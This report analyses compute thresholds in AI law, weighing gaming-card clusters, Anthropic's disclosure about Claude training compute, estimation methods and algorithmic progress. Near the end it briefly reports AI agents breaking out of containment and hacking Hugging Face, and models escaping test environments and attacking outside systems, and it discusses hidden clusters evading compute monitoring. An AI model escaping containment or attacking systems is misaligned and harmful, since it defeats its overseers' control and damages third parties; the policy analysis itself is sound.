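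Gaming cards cost less than H100s to buy, but more once the site is included. In the standard case, servers with 195,000 gaming cards would cost about $730 million, compared with $1.0 billion for enough H100s, storage and networking included. But the cards alone draw 88 MW. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, a site for them would cost at least $1.05 billion, compared with $570 million for the H100s. The totals are $1.8 billion for gaming cards and $1.6 billion for H100s, so gaming cards save money only for an owner who already has the space and power, or who gets well over 40% utilization from them.

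Training to 10^26 FLOP would cost about as much on gaming cards as on H100s, and more than on GB200s. Luo and colleagues estimate that an RTX 5090 costs them $0.31 an hour, with hardware and electricity spread over five years. At 192 TFLOPS, 10^26 FLOP takes 145 million card-hours, or $45 million. At SemiAnalysis' ownership costs, the same job in 8-bit at 35% utilization costs about $47 million on H100s and $30 million on GB200s. Gaming cards do save money for a university laboratory that would otherwise rent H200s at $4 an hour, but not for a company large enough to own tens of thousands of GB200s.

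Nvidia's licensing terms are another obstacle. Under its driver licence, software for GeForce cards, the brand that includes the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", and commercial hosting is prohibited. Another Nvidia licence has the same ban, with an exception for blockchain processing. Luo and colleagues say these restrictions are why the RTX 5090 has no sizeable public rental market. A developer would have to buy the cards, and running them in a data centre would risk a dispute with the supplier it depends on for its other chips.

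### What is possible and what has been done

Luo and colleagues documented one of the few complete training runs on a cluster of gaming cards. They trained their best model, which has 2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days, using 24 RTX 5090s at first and 96 later. The run took about 1.7×10^22 FLOP. Volunteer networks may have done larger runs on home computers.

| Model | Chips | Training compute | Fraction of 10^26 |
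|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 10,000 V100s | 3.2×10^23 FLOP | 1/320 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 3,072 V100s | 4.2×10^22 FLOP | 1/2,400 |
| Puro-2B | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 1.7×10^22 FLOP | 1/6,000 |

There is good evidence that V100s could reach 10^26 FLOP. Nearly all of the Summit supercomputer trained a single network at 45% of peak, GPT-3 was trained on V100s with 175 billion parameters, and the chips have fast links and come in data-centre servers. However, the Summit network was tiny, FP16 caused large experiments to fail in at least one project, and no one has published a language model run on much more than 10,000 V100s. A strong team could probably solve these problems, particularly if it spread the run over a year on 63,000 chips, but it would have no reason to, because newer chips would deliver more compute from the same power.

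A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on RTX 4090s is possible only in theory, and a year-long run is unlikely to work. Small clusters of gaming cards reach 60–70% of their real peak, software can work around much of the memory shortage, and 48,000 RTX 4090s could finish in a year at about the standard utilization. But that cluster would be 500 times the size of Luo and colleagues', and larger clusters fail more often. Sun and colleagues cite a failure every 12 hours for a thousand A100s. At that rate, 48,000 cards would have one every 15 minutes. The 195,000 cards needed for a 90-day run would have one every 4 minutes, which is about as long as a fast recovery takes.

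A run of 10^25 FLOP is more plausible because it also calls for a smaller model. Training a dense model with 130 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP. One copy of that model fits on 35 RTX 4090s, so the pipeline would be much shorter and the cards would be idle far less. A 90-day run would need 19,500 cards, and it would still use 600 times as much compute as Luo and colleagues did.

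## Do the thresholds still mark the most capable models?

The 10^26 FLOP threshold no longer covers every frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took far less compute than the threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

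Even if an inspector used an accurate chip count to prove that a site stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the site could still have produced one of the best models in the world.

Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the definition of a "frontier model" in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if at least one of its models passes 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably covers more of them, since McCandlish expects that an American threshold at that level would cover additional Claude models.

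### What the statement leaves open

McCandlish named no models and gave no totals, and his wording allows for exceptions among the very top models. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, commented on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He thinks the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the post, Anthropic has clarified that its figures include post-training, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the low totals.

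Distillation might explain some of them. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, its own training compute could be below 10^26 FLOP, even though it would not exist without a model trained above that level. The statement would then overstate what a developer can achieve with 10^26 FLOP alone. It's also unclear from the statement whether Anthropic counted the compute for synthetic data, which EU rules include and the American laws don't mention.

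Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, and a reputation for efficiency is good for business. But McCandlish used the claim to argue for a rule that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and he acknowledged that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

### How many models are above each threshold?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described leading models very differently four days earlier, putting them at roughly 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the number without giving a source.

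Both men could be right if Sacks meant only the very largest runs, but the public estimates are lower than his. Epoch AI estimates 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Nesov assumes 3×10^26 for the first version of Fable and guesses about 1.5×10^27 for a larger Anthropic model whose pre-training the company has postponed until January 2027. A figure of 10^27 fits the next generation of models better than most models on sale now.

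Epoch AI's counts by threshold are older:

| Threshold | Models by mid-2025 | Projection for the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and 22 more that Epoch AI could not rule out | not given |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 with a numerical estimate above it | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| 10^27 FLOP | none | not given |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and must have taken more compute, probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. If several of Opus 4's successors stayed under 10^26, the upper half of that range now looks unlikely, and Grok 3 may have been the only model above the threshold.

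The projection, from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), assumed that the largest run's compute would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that other models would be spread out below it much as in the past. This gives 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, or from 61 to 528 under more cautious and more aggressive assumptions. Crowell & Moring's "handful" in mid-2026 is closer to the cautious scenario. The method can't account for leading developers that stay below the threshold because they don't need to exceed it.

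### What prices, budgets and test scores reveal

Nesov had earlier estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 series from its price per token. Subtracting the company's profit margin from that price gives a rough cost of producing a token. The cost depends on how many active parameters the model has and how efficiently the chips run it, so an analyst with figures for cost and efficiency can estimate the number of parameters. Multiplying that number by an assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters gives the amount of training data, and the parameter rule then gives the compute.

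After McCandlish's statement, he changed several of these assumptions:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3×10^26 FLOP | 7×10^25 FLOP |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
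| H100s' worth of compute | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The token and FLOP totals follow from Nesov's other figures. The changes look small individually, but together they reduce the compute by a factor of four. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a smaller model also trains on less data, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The number of chips falls by only half, because Nesov now assumes 16-bit training, which is slower.

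Nesov chose the new guess to fit the statement, so it isn't independent evidence. But it shows that prices only loosely constrain estimates of training compute, since the same prices were compatible with a model three times above California's threshold and with one comfortably below it.

A developer's total spending is an even worse guide to the size of its training runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At SemiAnalysis' cost for a large owner, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $82 million, so that would have paid for about 120 such runs. Most of the money presumably goes into serving customers and running experiments, and we can't tell from the total how much went into any one run.

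When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. To check the method, it left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

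The method overestimates compute for models that are unusually efficient. DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 4.6×10^24 from its scores. Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24, but the estimate was 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithms had improved since the release of the models the method is based on. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, as McCandlish believes, the method should overestimate Claude's compute too.

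### What better algorithms do to the chip count

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls threefold every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 32,500 H100s for 90 days, would take 3.3×10^25 FLOP and 10,800 chips next year. The year after, it would take 1.1×10^25 FLOP and 3,600 chips. The outcome depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
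|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 32,500 | 21,700 | 14,400 | 9,600 |
| 3-fold | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 5-fold | 32,500 | 6,500 | 1,300 | 260 |

Faster chips reduce the number further. Rubins are about four times as fast as H100s at 16-bit precision, so after two years at the middle rate, roughly 890 of them would be enough. They would fill about a dozen racks and draw just over 2 MW, far below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre.

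The best-known evidence for a threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 results that language models from 2012 to 2023 achieved on standard texts. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was wide, from five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

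*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes what that rate means. The earlier work implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions on small models and added estimates from other research, they could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the move to transformers, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. If they are right, someone training on a few hundred hidden chips benefits much less from progress than a large laboratory does. A one-time change like the move to transformers may also not happen again.

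Both studies measure loss, so they miss improvements from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. The top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. These figures don't show how much less compute is needed each year, because developers were also using more of it. Still, they suggest that estimates based on loss alone understate how quickly the compute needed for the abilities that worry lawmakers is falling.

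The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Nesov guesses that the year's new pre-training methods were worth about a factor of three, which would match the older trend. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls to a third each year, a threshold meant to mark that level has to fall tenfold about every 25 months. A threshold meant to mark the largest training runs would have to rise 4.6-fold a year if Epoch AI's growth assumption holds. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to be 1.1×10^25 FLOP to mark the same ability, or 2.1×10^27 FLOP to mark the largest runs.

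backslashN sees the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone publish better algorithms on the assumption that monitors watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models already take less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters could catch up sooner than the plan allows for. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If the first version of Fable took 3×10^26 FLOP and this year's methods save a factor of three, a new model of equal ability still takes 10^26. A site that can do that in 90 days is large enough to find, at least if it uses H100s. But at the same rate of progress, his argument would hold for only a year or two.

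### The case for 10^25

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. Its best argument is the disclosure, because a rule for the most capable models should cover models that recently set the standard. Lowering the threshold is also simple, because developers already estimate training compute, and those that sell in Europe have to know whether their models are above 10^25 FLOP.

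McCandlish also points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. But the law only requires reports of "critical" safety incidents, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the hack reportable.

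Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it translated existing policy ideas into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's terms were unacceptable. Lowering a threshold applies a law to more models without making the law stricter.

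It also needs regular revision. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match models that now take just under 10^26 FLOP will fall below the new threshold in about two years.

### The case for a higher threshold

Sacks argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden a small company more than a large one. Rules that apply far below the frontier could therefore protect the biggest laboratories from competition. In October, he wrote that Anthropic's bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

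For a large cloud company that owns its chips, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $8 million on H100s and $5 million on GB200s. A start-up would pay more to rent the chips, but a well-funded one could afford it. The cost will keep falling as chips improve, while the threshold stays the same.

His claim that leading models are at about 10^27 FLOP is the weak part of his argument. A threshold near that level would exempt small developers, but it would also exempt most of this year's Claude models. Lawmakers can protect small companies more directly by adding a test of company size, like the revenue test for California's heaviest duties. Anthropic's recommendation is also limited to large developers. A size test would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, but compute thresholds already handle such companies badly.

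### The case for testing abilities

Measuring what a model can do doesn't require knowing how much compute went into it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most laws on frontier AI assume progress comes from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason when they are used.

California's government moved in this direction in November by recommending baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposals would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. They respond to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments or attacked outside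 systems. For that kind of danger, a model's behaviour is clearly more relevant than its training compute. But applying standards to all companies makes Sacks's concern about small developers more pressing, unless the requirements grow with the risk.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or better pre-training algorithms, so a limit on loss, unlike one on FLOP, automatically adjusts for part of algorithmic progress.

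Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply on the day of McCandlish's disclosure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written summary in Japanese, gives these figures from the article:

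| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 score higher because of their additional training. Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores for o1 and o3. Anthropic saw the same effect in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

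According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by altering how they organize training or format the test. He adds that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He proposes instead to track things such as general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Testing models directly has also become harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the research group METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Testing also requires access to the model, whereas an inspector without access can still work out from the chips how large the training run could have been.
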